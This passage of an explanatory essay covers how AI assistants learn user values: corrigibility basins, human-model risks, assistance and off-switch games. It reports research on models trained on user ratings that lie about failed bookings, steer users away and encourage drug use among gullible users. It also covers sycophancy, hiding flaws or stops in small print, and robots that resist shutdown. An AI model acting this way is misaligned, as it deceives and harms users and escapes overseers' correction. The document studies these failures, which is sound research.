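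Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of wishes because nobody has a reliable way to put a goal into an AI's preferences, and the attempt becomes harder and more dangerous as the goal becomes more detailed. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Soares also said the difficulty was making the AI care. Bensinger doubted that skill with language solved a major part of the problem, and asked how, concretely, it would help people control a superintelligence.

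A participant in the discussion summed up Barnett's suggestion as a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Another objected that code can also call a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this makes AI safe. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, while a language model can share the reasoning of the system that makes the decision. The defenders have a point in the case of a flight assistant, because even a stranger would probably give useful advice after reading the user's whole history. But the assistant also has to act on that advice when something else would earn it a better rating.

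Some commenters doubted that anyone could say whether GPT-4 has preferences or only predicts them. One argued that current models do care about their users' preferences, and that the more practical question is whether they would still care under much stronger pressure to achieve results, or when someone tries to talk them out of their rules. Developers can test at least some of that.

Both sides of this argument expect capable AI systems to have good models of humans, which makes premise 3 much less of an obstacle. But to escape the bootstrapping problem, the assistant must also be disposed to use its model of humans to correct itself, a condition the four premises don't mention. Reminders often helped AI models use what they knew in the *SimpleToM* stories, but a reminder would do less for an assistant whose training had given it a reason to stay silent.

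### When errors shrink and when they grow

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, gives the main argument that an assistant can start with imperfect values and improve. A corrigible assistant, broadly defined, helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Even if it knows the user's preferences only approximately, it knows the user would like it to understand them better, so it will help people correct it. It will also try to make any successor it builds closer to the user's preferences than it is. Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this works a basin of attraction. He compares the assistant to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a small stumble does no harm there.

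Christiano thinks an agent can start without a particularly accurate model of humans and still predict that people want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. If an assistant is considering an action because it would mislead the user, it shouldn't have trouble predicting that the user would object. So the assistant could badly misjudge how much the user values sleep and still be right about the few preferences that allow the user to correct it.

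A toy rule shows how a basin works. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let e be the size of the error in what the assistant has learned about the user, with 0 meaning no error. After each round of corrections,

new error = 0.7e + 0.5e²

The term 0.7e is the error that would remain after a round of corrections if the assistant understood them properly, a reduction of 30 per cent. The term 0.5e² is the new error it adds by misreading them. The error is squared because an assistant with a larger error misreads more of the evidence and also makes worse mistakes when it does. The two effects balance when 0.5e² equals 0.3e, at e = 0.6. Errors below 0.6 shrink towards zero, and errors above it grow.

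Now suppose something also adds 0.02 to the error in every round, however good the assistant is. For example, users might regularly misread a confirmation page before they rate a booking. The error then settles near 0.08 instead of shrinking to zero, and the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.52.

| Starting error | Added in each round | After one round | After five rounds | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
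| 0.55 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.14 | More than 40 |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

An assistant with the same starting error of 0.55 can therefore recover or fail, and the two cases differ by only 0.02 after one round. If more than 0.045 is added in each round, no basin is left and the error grows from every starting point. In this model, premise 4 describes an assistant above the threshold. An assistant below it also misreads evidence, but it learns more from each round than it gets wrong.

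Christiano calls his claim a simplification and acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would make it stop accepting correction. His argument about easy predictions mostly concerns situations like those the assistant met in training. The argument also requires the assistant to accept correction because the user wants it to. If the assistant accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it believes it shares with the user, a slight difference between their goals can make them adversaries.

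### What it takes to be inside the basin

Dearnaley tried to work out how much an AI must know for the argument to succeed, and he names three requirements. The AI must be willing to change its goals, the changes must aim at what people want, and each round of changes must bring it closer overall without taking it out of the basin. To aim at what people want, the AI must understand that they would like it to share their values, which he considers fairly obvious, and it must care about that.

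He then breaks the argument into 23 steps and lists the knowledge an AI would need for most of them, from statistics to psychology. In one step, the AI recognises that the people who built it were fallible, so its goals may contain errors. In another, it realises that it can't use its present goals to judge a proposed change to them, because keeping them would always look best by their own standard. A later step covers causes of human error, including tiredness, common biases and how few things people can keep in mind at once. When he tried a few steps on GPT-4, it got most of them right, and he judged it close to the basin but perhaps not inside it.

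In the most disputed step, Dearnaley argues that a manufactured thing takes its purpose from its maker, so an AI should want what its makers would have wanted for it. A commenter objected that "purpose" has two meanings, the reason someone built a thing and the goal the thing pursues. An AI could recognise that its makers had given it the wrong goal and keep pursuing it. Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting an AI to act consistently on its makers' purpose. His 23 steps detail what the AI would have to know, but they assume much of its motivation to act on that purpose.

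He also says that too much self-interest could put an AI outside the basin. An AI with a little self-interest might accept that this is a flaw and let people remove it, but one as self-interested as a human probably would not. Language models learn from the writing of self-interested people and may become self-interested themselves. So the pretraining that gives an assistant its model of humans could also move it closer to the edge of the basin.

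In the comments, Dearnaley says that a value learner converges by construction if its priors are not completely wrong. But as the flight example showed, it also needs a list of explanations that includes the true one, and evidence that singles it out.

### When the user is wrong too

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, raised a different doubt about Christiano's argument. The person who corrects the AI may be wrong about their own values. They might give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to listen to arguments against their moral views, or fail to see the dangers of an unfamiliar technology. A corrigible AI helps this person get what they now prefer, so the outcome could still be bad. Dai argues that to expect a good outcome, we would have to assume a second basin of attraction, around what people really value. If that basin exists, an AI that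 tries to learn human values directly might also end up in it, which would remove much of the reason to prefer corrigibility.

Dai's doubt also applies to ordinary assistants. Suppose a user hates being corrected and tells the assistant never to question a booking. A corrigible assistant will comply, and the user will keep paying 50 euros extra because they don't know about one of the trains. If the toy rule measures error against the user's current preferences, the assistant can reach zero error while the user still makes this mistake.

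One commenter on Dai's essay thought the basin is probably wide in some directions and narrow in others. An AI that looked for values as careful people do, by checking its own reasoning for mistakes, might remove errors faster than it introduced them. Another commenter argued that such distortions are disastrous only if they become permanent, and that corrigibility is meant to prevent that. Dai answered that a person's unwillingness to reconsider could make the distortions permanent. He added that people might at least be able to inspect what a value-learning AI had concluded about this unwillingness and see that it was unsafe.

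### When the tests run out

Jeremy Gillen objects to the idea of a basin on practical grounds in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He imagines an engineer who has to build a cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. The engineer soon finds and fixes the leaks and the drag. But the customer needs the ship to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and lake tests won't reveal a bolt that fails only when rusty and under far more strain. To fix that, the engineer needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

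Gillen thinks developers who improve an AI by finding and correcting its faults are in the same position. They will soon correct every fault that shows up in tests, and then they will have nothing left to learn from. Other faults will appear only after the AI has run large research projects, changed its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. In his examples from human psychology, a person may keep up a good habit until they examine it and find that they don't endorse it, or seek the approval of an imagined mentor until they know more than the mentor does. Training adds to the problem, because developers can train against examples of bad behaviour until it disappears without knowing whether they have removed the cause.

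To show this with the toy rule, suppose the misreading term is 0.5e² in tests but doubles to e² in later use, when the tasks are unfamiliar. The threshold then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If an assistant starts with an error of 0.4, its developers would see the error fall every time they tested it, to 0.36 after one round of corrections, but in use the same round would raise it to 0.44.

A corrigible AI could in theory warn the people overseeing it about how it might change. Gillen answers that the AI, like them, would mostly be guessing about its future self. A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the AI notices a problem as it arises and reports it. Others pointed out that people often take years to drop a habit they no longer endorse, and that people usually lose religious faith in steps. Gillen accepted that some changes would be slow enough to catch, but he expects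 many to be sudden or too messy to recognise.

Gillen concludes that this way of developing a highly capable AI is almost certain to fail. He bases this on his own attempts to list the faults that testing wouldn't reveal, and he says such estimates are hard to make without bias. His argument shows that success in tests isn't enough, but it doesn't show that failure is nearly certain. It also applies less strongly to a flight assistant that doesn't redesign itself, though a new airline, a family emergency or access to the user's bank account could still take that assistant well outside the conditions of its tests.

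### What would have to be measured

Researchers would need to measure a real assistant's error to find out which side of the threshold it is on, and that requires knowing what the user wants. They know what simulated users want because those preferences are part of the program. With real users, the nearest substitute might be to show people all the relevant facts, let them sleep on it and treat the choice they then make as correct. This would deal with the missing train and most impulses, but not with the distorted values that worry Dai.

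The researchers would then have to start the assistant from several different errors, because a single run that improves shows that one starting point lies inside the basin, but not how close the edge is. They could deliberately put errors into the assistant's model of people, for example by making it certain that users always read confirmations properly, and measure how wrong the model is after every round of corrections. Shah and colleagues came close to this when they ran the same training from a roughly correct planner and from an untrained one and got opposite results. They tested no starting points in between, so their experiment doesn't locate the edge.

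The runs must also be long enough to show where the error levels off. An assistant whose error has settled at 0.08 will look as stable as one whose error has reached zero, and only a comparison with the user's known preferences will tell them apart. To meet Gillen's objection, the researchers would have to repeat the measurements with new tasks, new kinds of user and wider powers for the assistant, and check whether corrections still work as well. These tests can reveal a falling threshold, but they can't cover conditions nobody has thought of.

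Finally, they would have to measure how willing the assistant is to accept correction, separately from what it knows. They could let it find a mistake that it could hide to get a better rating, and see whether it tells the user. There seems to be little evidence of this kind for the most ambitious proposals. Max Harms wants developers to train AI with corrigibility as its only goal, and expects that an AI that is nearly corrigible would tend to become more so. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a podcast episode with him, Harms knows of essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers that have tested the idea.

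## What harm can a better model of the user do?

An assistant that hides a mistake to get a better rating will succeed more often if it understands its user. Suppose a user complains about a direct flight because they misread the confirmation and think it has two stops. An assistant that works this out can correct them by showing the booking. But it also learns that this user skims confirmations, so next time it could mention a real stop only in the small print and get no complaint. That would be a case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. An assistant can misuse what it learns from a user's other mistakes in the same way.

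| What the assistant has worked out | How to fix the problem | How to prevent a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The user thinks there is no early train | Mention the train | Book the dearer late flight and say nothing |
| The user skims confirmations | Show the number of stops in large letters | Mention a real stop only in the small print |
| The user books on impulse and regrets it by morning | Check again the next day | Ask for a rating straight away |

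### The case for avoiding human models

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged safety researchers to put more effort into AI that doesn't model people at all. They were thinking of systems far more capable than a flight assistant and didn't claim their arguments were decisive. Rohin Shah replied in written comments and discussed the question with Garrabrant again in 2021.

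Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people examine the design before anyone builds it. Their approval is better evidence that the design is good if the AI knows about transit and nothing about its judges. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tenth of an AI's designs are good and that good designs always pass the audit. If bad designs pass only by accident, 5 per cent of the time, then 69 per cent of the designs that pass are good. If the AI knows what impresses people and half of its bad designs pass, the figure falls to 18 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second case to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. Shah agreed that independent audits help, but thought designing the AI well in the first place mattered far more. He added that the audit checks whether a design suits people,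 so an AI that passes must already know something about what people want.

They also worried that a programming error would do more damage in an AI that understands people, in three ways:

- **Wrongly encoded values.** An AI that pursues the exact opposite of what people want, because of a misplaced minus sign, is worse than one that obsessively solves puzzles. Shah didn't expect anyone to build an AI around a formula that they could never correct.
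- **Manipulation.** A good psychological model would help an AI predict which loopholes its overseers will miss. Shah agreed with this.
- **Threats.** If an AI cares about what people value, someone could threaten those things to control it. Shah replied that the danger arises only if the AI shares our values, and that he would still prefer an AI that does.

Two further concerns depend on how closely a model of a person resembles a person. A detailed enough simulation might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such simulations mind crime. An AI that predicts goal-directed people might also develop parts with goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human models added only a little to this second risk, and Shah agreed. He expected people to stop mind crime fairly quickly if they succeeded in aligning AI.

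### Oversight teaches an AI about its overseers

By 2021, Garrabrant had a different main reason for caution. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether an AI is thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. He therefore thought it would be easier to keep the AI from thinking about people at all.

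Shah replied that how much an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task. An AI that sells things will learn a lot about people, and one that solves physics problems will learn little, even if people train it. Garrabrant pointed out that many safety proposals have people judge the AI's reasoning as well as its answers. Whether a physics answer is right has little to do with people, but their judgments of what counts as good reasoning reveal how they think. Shah accepted this and guessed, with numbers he admitted to making up, that such oversight might increase what a physics AI learns about people tenfold, and what a marketing AI learns by 1 per cent.

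Shah came to object to avoiding human models mainly because it would mean giving up much of the human oversight that could make an AI a great deal safer. An AI that people oversee closely will learn about them anyway. If nobody checks its reasoning, it may reach correct answers by methods that nobody understands. Shah also doubted that ignorance would protect people for long, since a very capable AI seeking more resources would have a reason to study the people around it and might learn quickly. He and Garrabrant agreed that avoiding human models and relying on oversight carry different kinds of risk. Garrabrant wanted research on both. Shah thought oversight far more likely to work, though he favoured steering AI towards science and manufacturing and away from marketing.

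Large language models have largely made the proposal obsolete for assistants. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated world, and developers chose to train assistants on text. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students and had GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 infer each student's political views. The students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's understanding at least somewhat accurate in 71 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 per cent.

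The proposal still makes sense for specialised scientific systems, such as Shah's example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But an assistant constantly has to turn vague requests into correct instructions, and Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that they could not see how to do that without modelling people.

### A recommender that knows its viewers' weaknesses

The harm an assistant does with its human model may come from the knowledge itself or from the goal it pursues. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, built a simulation that helps to separate the two. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, such as certain genres and characters, and five more describe how easily tricks such as cliffhangers hook them. Every video has ten matching numbers.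 The probability that the user watches to the end is

e^(−D − T)

Here D measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and T measures how far its tricks are from the user's weaknesses. (Both are squared distances.) Only preferences affect how much the user benefits from watching:

value to the user = 10 − 100 × D

A value of zero means the user would have been equally well off doing something else. Suppose one video has D = 0.05 and T = 0.75. The user will finish it with probability 0.45, and its value to them is 5. Another has D = 0.15 and T = 0.10. The user will finish it with probability 0.78, but its value to them is −5. A recommender designed to maximize the number of videos people finish will choose the second.

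In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of 150 users, a recommender that knew everything about the user and tried to get videos watched succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, but the average value to the user was about −2.4. Another recommender, which chose the video that best matched the user's preferences, got only 46 per cent of its videos watched, but the average value was about +3. The first recommender also knew the user's preferences perfectly and could have made the same choices as the second, so the harm came from its goal.

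Even when a recommender's goal is wrong, what it knows about the user affects how much harm it does. Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that tried to get videos watched but started out knowing only the user's weaknesses or only the user's preferences. The one that knew only weaknesses did the most harm at first, then less as it learned what the user liked. The one that knew only preferences did the least harm at first, then more as it discovered the weaknesses. An AI that knows only what people value has to offer them something they value. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and working backwards from behaviour.

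That ranking follows partly from the set-up, which defines tricks as worthless to the user. The advice is also hard for a flight assistant to follow. Armstrong's own theorem with Mindermann implies that the assistant can't infer a preference from a cancelled booking without assumptions about the mistakes people make.

### Training on users' approval

Developers can train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the possible effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the model to produce more of what earned a thumbs up and less of what earned a thumbs down, then repeated the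 process with new conversations.

In one of the four settings, a user asks for a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the error. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

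In another setting, users described personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers varied the share of users who would reward the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2 per cent would, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It identified the users who would reward encouragement by clues in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model still targeted these users when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

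Training can favour targeted harm even if only 2 per cent of users reward it. Suppose a thumbs up is worth 1 and a thumbs down −1, and that 98 users in 100 reward sound advice while two reward encouragement. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, which earns 0.96 on average. A model that can tell them apart earns 1 by giving sound advice to the 98 and encouragement to the two. The slightly wrong reward therefore favours targeted harm only when the model can tell these users apart.

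The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and for excessive agreement with users often failed to detect the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the model's scores were the same as before training.

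Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and their models are old and small by 2026 standards, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned to misbehave. Their experiments show that such training can produce targeting, but not how often it has done so in products. The researchers expect paid evaluators to be harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

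### Telling users what they want to hear

Researchers have much more evidence about a milder problem, sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they need correcting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human feedback makes it worse. In their idealised version of training, the probability of each response is multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief with probability p, and the reward is 1 for endorsing the belief and 0 for correcting it. After training, the probability of endorsement is

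p × e^β / (p × e^β + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a model that endorsed the belief 30 per cent of the time now does so 54 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent with β = 2. A model that endorsed it 1 per cent of the time rises to only 2.7 per cent with β = 1. In this account, training amplifies a bias that is already in the reward. Sycophancy can increase even when correcting the user earns more on average, if a few agreeable responses earn extremely high rewards. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for sycophancy in April 2025, and Shapira and colleagues cite a company report that blames such lapses on giving too much weight to short-term preferences.

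Human ratings favour agreement only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether people preferred the more agreeable response in three large collections of ratings. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred response was more agreeable 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public compares models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

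But when users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer's reward may therefore encourage very different behavior depending on who gives the ratings and what they are asked to judge, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test this by training models on the ratings.

In another experiment, they gave 14 models a statement from an invented user, with or without a paragraph describing that user. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a description of somebody else made little difference. Jain and colleagues found something similar with real students. When models received a summary of a student's past conversations, they became more agreeable when giving personal advice, by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet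 4. The models' explanations of political topics also reflected the student's views more closely, but only when the models could infer those views accurately.

Accurate information about a user often makes current models less likely to disagree when they should, but this isn't inevitable. The description raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus, and the summaries had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. These differences suggest that training affects how a model uses the information. Some of the added agreement may not be flattery, since knowing someone's circumstances can also make a doubtful claim seem more reasonable.

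### Right and slightly wrong objectives

If an assistant has the right objective, a more accurate human model should usually help. Assuming an unwatched video is worth nothing, recommending the video worth 5 that the user will finish with probability 0.45 is worth 2.2 on average. A recommender that also knew the user's weaknesses might find a video worth 4 that they would finish with probability 0.77, for an average of 3.1. Gorman and Armstrong didn't test such a recommender. It would use cliffhangers to get people to watch what is good for them, and some people would object to that. So the right objective has to cover outcomes and also how users want an assistant to influence them.

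Even then, a record of which details a user overlooks would be valuable to a fraudster who stole it, whatever the assistant meant to do with it. Kumar and Garrabrant's point about audits also still applies, because the people checking the assistant can't assume its objective is right.

If the assistant's objective is slightly wrong, a better human model reduces honest mistakes, such as paying an extra 50 euros for a late flight, but also makes the assistant better at exploiting the flaw in its objective. Suppose a better model saves 98 users 50 euros each and leads the assistant to harm the other two. The average user is better off as long as the harm to each of the two is worth less than 2,450 euros, but encouraging someone's drug use could easily do more damage than that.

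A developer who looked only at ratings would see an improvement either way, because the two users who come to harm also give a thumbs up. A better check is to compare the assistant's responses to the same request from two users who differ only in how easily it could manipulate them. Williams and colleagues did this to illustrate their results, and the trained model treated the two users differently. But they knew which trait to vary because they had designed the users. Testers of a deployed assistant would have to guess which traits it had learned to respond to.

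## How can a value learner be built to depend less on correct diagnosis?

An assistant with a crude model of its user will misdiagnose mismatches, and one with a detailed model can exploit the user if its objective is slightly wrong. Designers can therefore try to make a wrong diagnosis less damaging. The main proposals still require the assistant to know something about people, and each fails differently when that knowledge is mistaken.

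| Design | What the assistant must know about people | What happens when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay uncertain and defer | How well the user's choices match what they want | It overrules a sensible user, or reads too much into approval |
| Learn only what the task needs | Everyday goals and common mistakes in that task | It repeats the user's errors or "corrects" their tastes |
| Leave the user in control | What the user would count as manipulation | It influences them in ways they would reject |
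| Increase the user's influence | Very little beyond which actions are theirs | It gives them power they don't need, sometimes at others' expense |
| Hedge between possible beliefs | What the user's competitors believe | The user loses ground in one of the possible futures |
| Follow the norms of a role | When a norm applies | It follows a good rule in the wrong case |

### Staying uncertain

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function. Only the person knows this function, so the assistant has to learn about it from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop the idea, contrasted it with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in an interview with Filan. With the ordinary method, a robot that inferred the goals behind someone's morning routine and adopted them as its own might wash its own face and try to drink coffee.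 In an assistance game, the robot would make the coffee while the person washed.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when such an assistant would let a person switch it off. The assistant has a plan, and it can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose a flight assistant plans to move the user to the 06:10 flight. It estimates a 0.7 probability that the change would be worth 40 euros to the user and a 0.3 probability that it would leave them the equivalent of 60 euros worse off. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 euros on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the user always chooses correctly, waiting for the user to decide is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 euros on average, because the user stops the plan whenever it is bad. With such a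 user, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the plan could be either good or bad.

Real users make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.7 × 40 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 60 × e = 28 − 46e

This is more than 10 only if e is below 0.39. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure of its plan will wait only if e is below about 0.07, and one that is completely sure will wait only for a user who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show when deferring would be wrong. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

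They also derive a general condition. If the assistant's belief about the plan's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the probability of approval rises with the plan's true worth, and C is the probability that the user overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains from the user's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the user overruled it at random. The assistant defers when the first term is larger. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a 2025 reworking in which the user first signals their preference, reaches the same main conclusion, that an assistant without uncertainty has no reason to keep its off switch when the user is imperfectly rational.

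The assistant's model of the human enters through e or S, and a correct diagnosis can make the assistant less willing to defer. If it works out that the user wrongly thinks there is no train, it will expect them to reject a good plan and may conclude that it should book the 06:10 without asking. The obvious solution is to tell the user about the train, but the game doesn't include that option.

Designers can't solve this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an assistant with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies defers more but is less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from. They also assume that the assistant can learn about the plan only from the user's decision. If there were another way, an assistant might disable the switch, find out what it needed and decide for itself.

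### When the human model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can either obey each one or do what it thinks the person really wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, the robot does better by occasionally disobeying. In the long run, it gains most from disobeying the people who give the worst orders.

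The researchers then gave simulated robots the wrong lists of features. Robots whose lists included irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have but still learned what the person wanted. Robots whose lists left features out disobeyed too much and could do worse than a robot that followed every order.

Suppose a flight assistant considers only fares, and its user orders a 140-euro flight when the alternatives cost 90 and 200 euros. Someone who likes low fares would take the 90-euro flight, and someone who likes high fares would take the 200-euro one, so no preference about fares makes the 140-euro flight the single best choice. The assistant will treat the order as a mistake and book something else. If it also considered departure times, it could explain the order by the user's wish to sleep later.

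Milli and her co-authors propose a way for a robot to check whether its list of features is missing any. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and counts how many it would have followed if each had been the first it received. If its list is complete, it should have followed nearly all of them. If the count is low, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. They also found that a robot doesn't need to assume the right human error rate if it ignores its priors and acts on the reward function that best fits the orders, because it then makes the same choices whatever rate it assumes.

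Like the robot arm's test for misfits, the check can't catch a wrong explanation that fits well. Missing features can also do lasting harm. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a robot keeps some chance of acting badly, however many orders it sees, if its preference model leaves out something the person cares about.

A programming error can be worse than a missing feature. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person prefers. In one robot in ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the −50 looks like +54. The faulty robot expects a good result in both cases, so it takes the risky action even when the person tells it to shut down. It is uncertain about the person's preferences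 but not about the formula that contains the error. The fault causes the −50 in 5 per cent of games. Across all robots, that is an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the gains from all the other games can offset.

Carey then considers repairs. If the programmer makes the robot shut down on command regardless of what it has inferred, the person can get an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down and achieve nothing. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for what it gives up fails if avoiding the command brings even a slight gain. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. He adds that the check by Milli and colleagues wouldn't replace such a module,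 because a robot that can't tell shutting down from another action might count every order as correctly predicted and still never shut down.

### The builder who hides the flaws

An assistant can also learn the wrong lesson by assuming that people respond sensibly to what it does. Suppose an assistant builds houses for a client who approves each one or has it torn down. It can build openly, in which case 80 per cent of the houses are flawless, or it can hide any flaws so well that the client never sees them. The assistant gives a probability of 0.5 that the client objects to its hiding flaws.

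| Outcome | Worth if the client objects to hidden flaws | Worth if the client likes them |
|---|---|---|
| Built openly and approved | 10 | 10 |
| Built with flaws hidden and approved | −100 | 11 |
| Torn down | 0 | 0 |

The assistant assumes the client knows what it is doing and always responds in the best way. An open house is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. A client who objects to hidden flaws would tear down the other kind, so that house is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. The open house is worth more, so the assistant builds openly if it is building only one house.

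But hiding the flaws once would seem to reveal whether the client approves. If the client does, the assistant could earn 11 instead of 8 on every later house. Allowing for the chance that the client disapproves, the average gain is 1.5 per later house. The test loses 2.5, so it seems worthwhile if at least two more houses follow.

The assistant hides the flaws, and the client, who hates being deceived, sees nothing wrong and approves. The assistant assumes that only someone who likes hidden flaws would approve, so it becomes certain that this client likes them. It then hides the flaws in every later house and loses 100 each time.

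A slightly better human model would prevent this. Suppose the assistant assigned a probability of 0.9 to a client who dislikes hidden flaws still approving, because they couldn't see them. Hiding the flaws would then be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 11 = −39.5, so the assistant wouldn't try it. Even if it did, approval would raise the probability that the client likes hidden flaws only from 0.5 to 0.53. The assistant must know that people can't object to what they can't see, but it doesn't need to know this particular client well.

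The same assumption can make an assistant withhold help. If it assumes that a person could solve a puzzle whenever they wanted to, it will take their giving up as a lack of interest and never offer a hint. A flight assistant could likewise assume that a user who fails to find the early train doesn't want it.

### People who try to teach

People often behave differently when they know an assistant is learning from them, and assistance games allow for this. By deliberately teaching the assistant, a user can overcome a limit that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes. Suppose a user who wants to sleep always books the late flight, while a user who doesn't mind books either flight equally often. If both kinds of user are equally likely at the start, one late booking raises the probability that the user wants to sleep to only two thirds, however reliably the user chooses. To give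 the assistant stronger evidence, the user could do something that only a person who valued sleep would do, such as paying extra to leave late.

But the assistant has to recognise the lesson. Hadfield-Menell shows that purely communicative behaviour can work extremely well when the two sides share a code, and arbitrarily badly when they don't. If the user pays extra to show how much sleep matters and the assistant concludes that the user likes expensive airlines, the lesson leaves it with a worse idea of what the user wants.

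### Assistance games in practice

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems, with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tried them in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help.

A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible moves before choosing one.

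The researchers compared eight human models. The table shows three of them, alongside real players. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts real players' moves when the players build alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to finish as efficiently as possible | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
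| Imitates recorded players and also plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The efficient planner predicted real people's behavior poorly. The pure imitator predicted single moves best, but its small errors built up and it worked too slowly. Assistants trained with the combined type of model generally did best. That type used recordings from only 18 sessions with five people, so a useful human model didn't require much data here.

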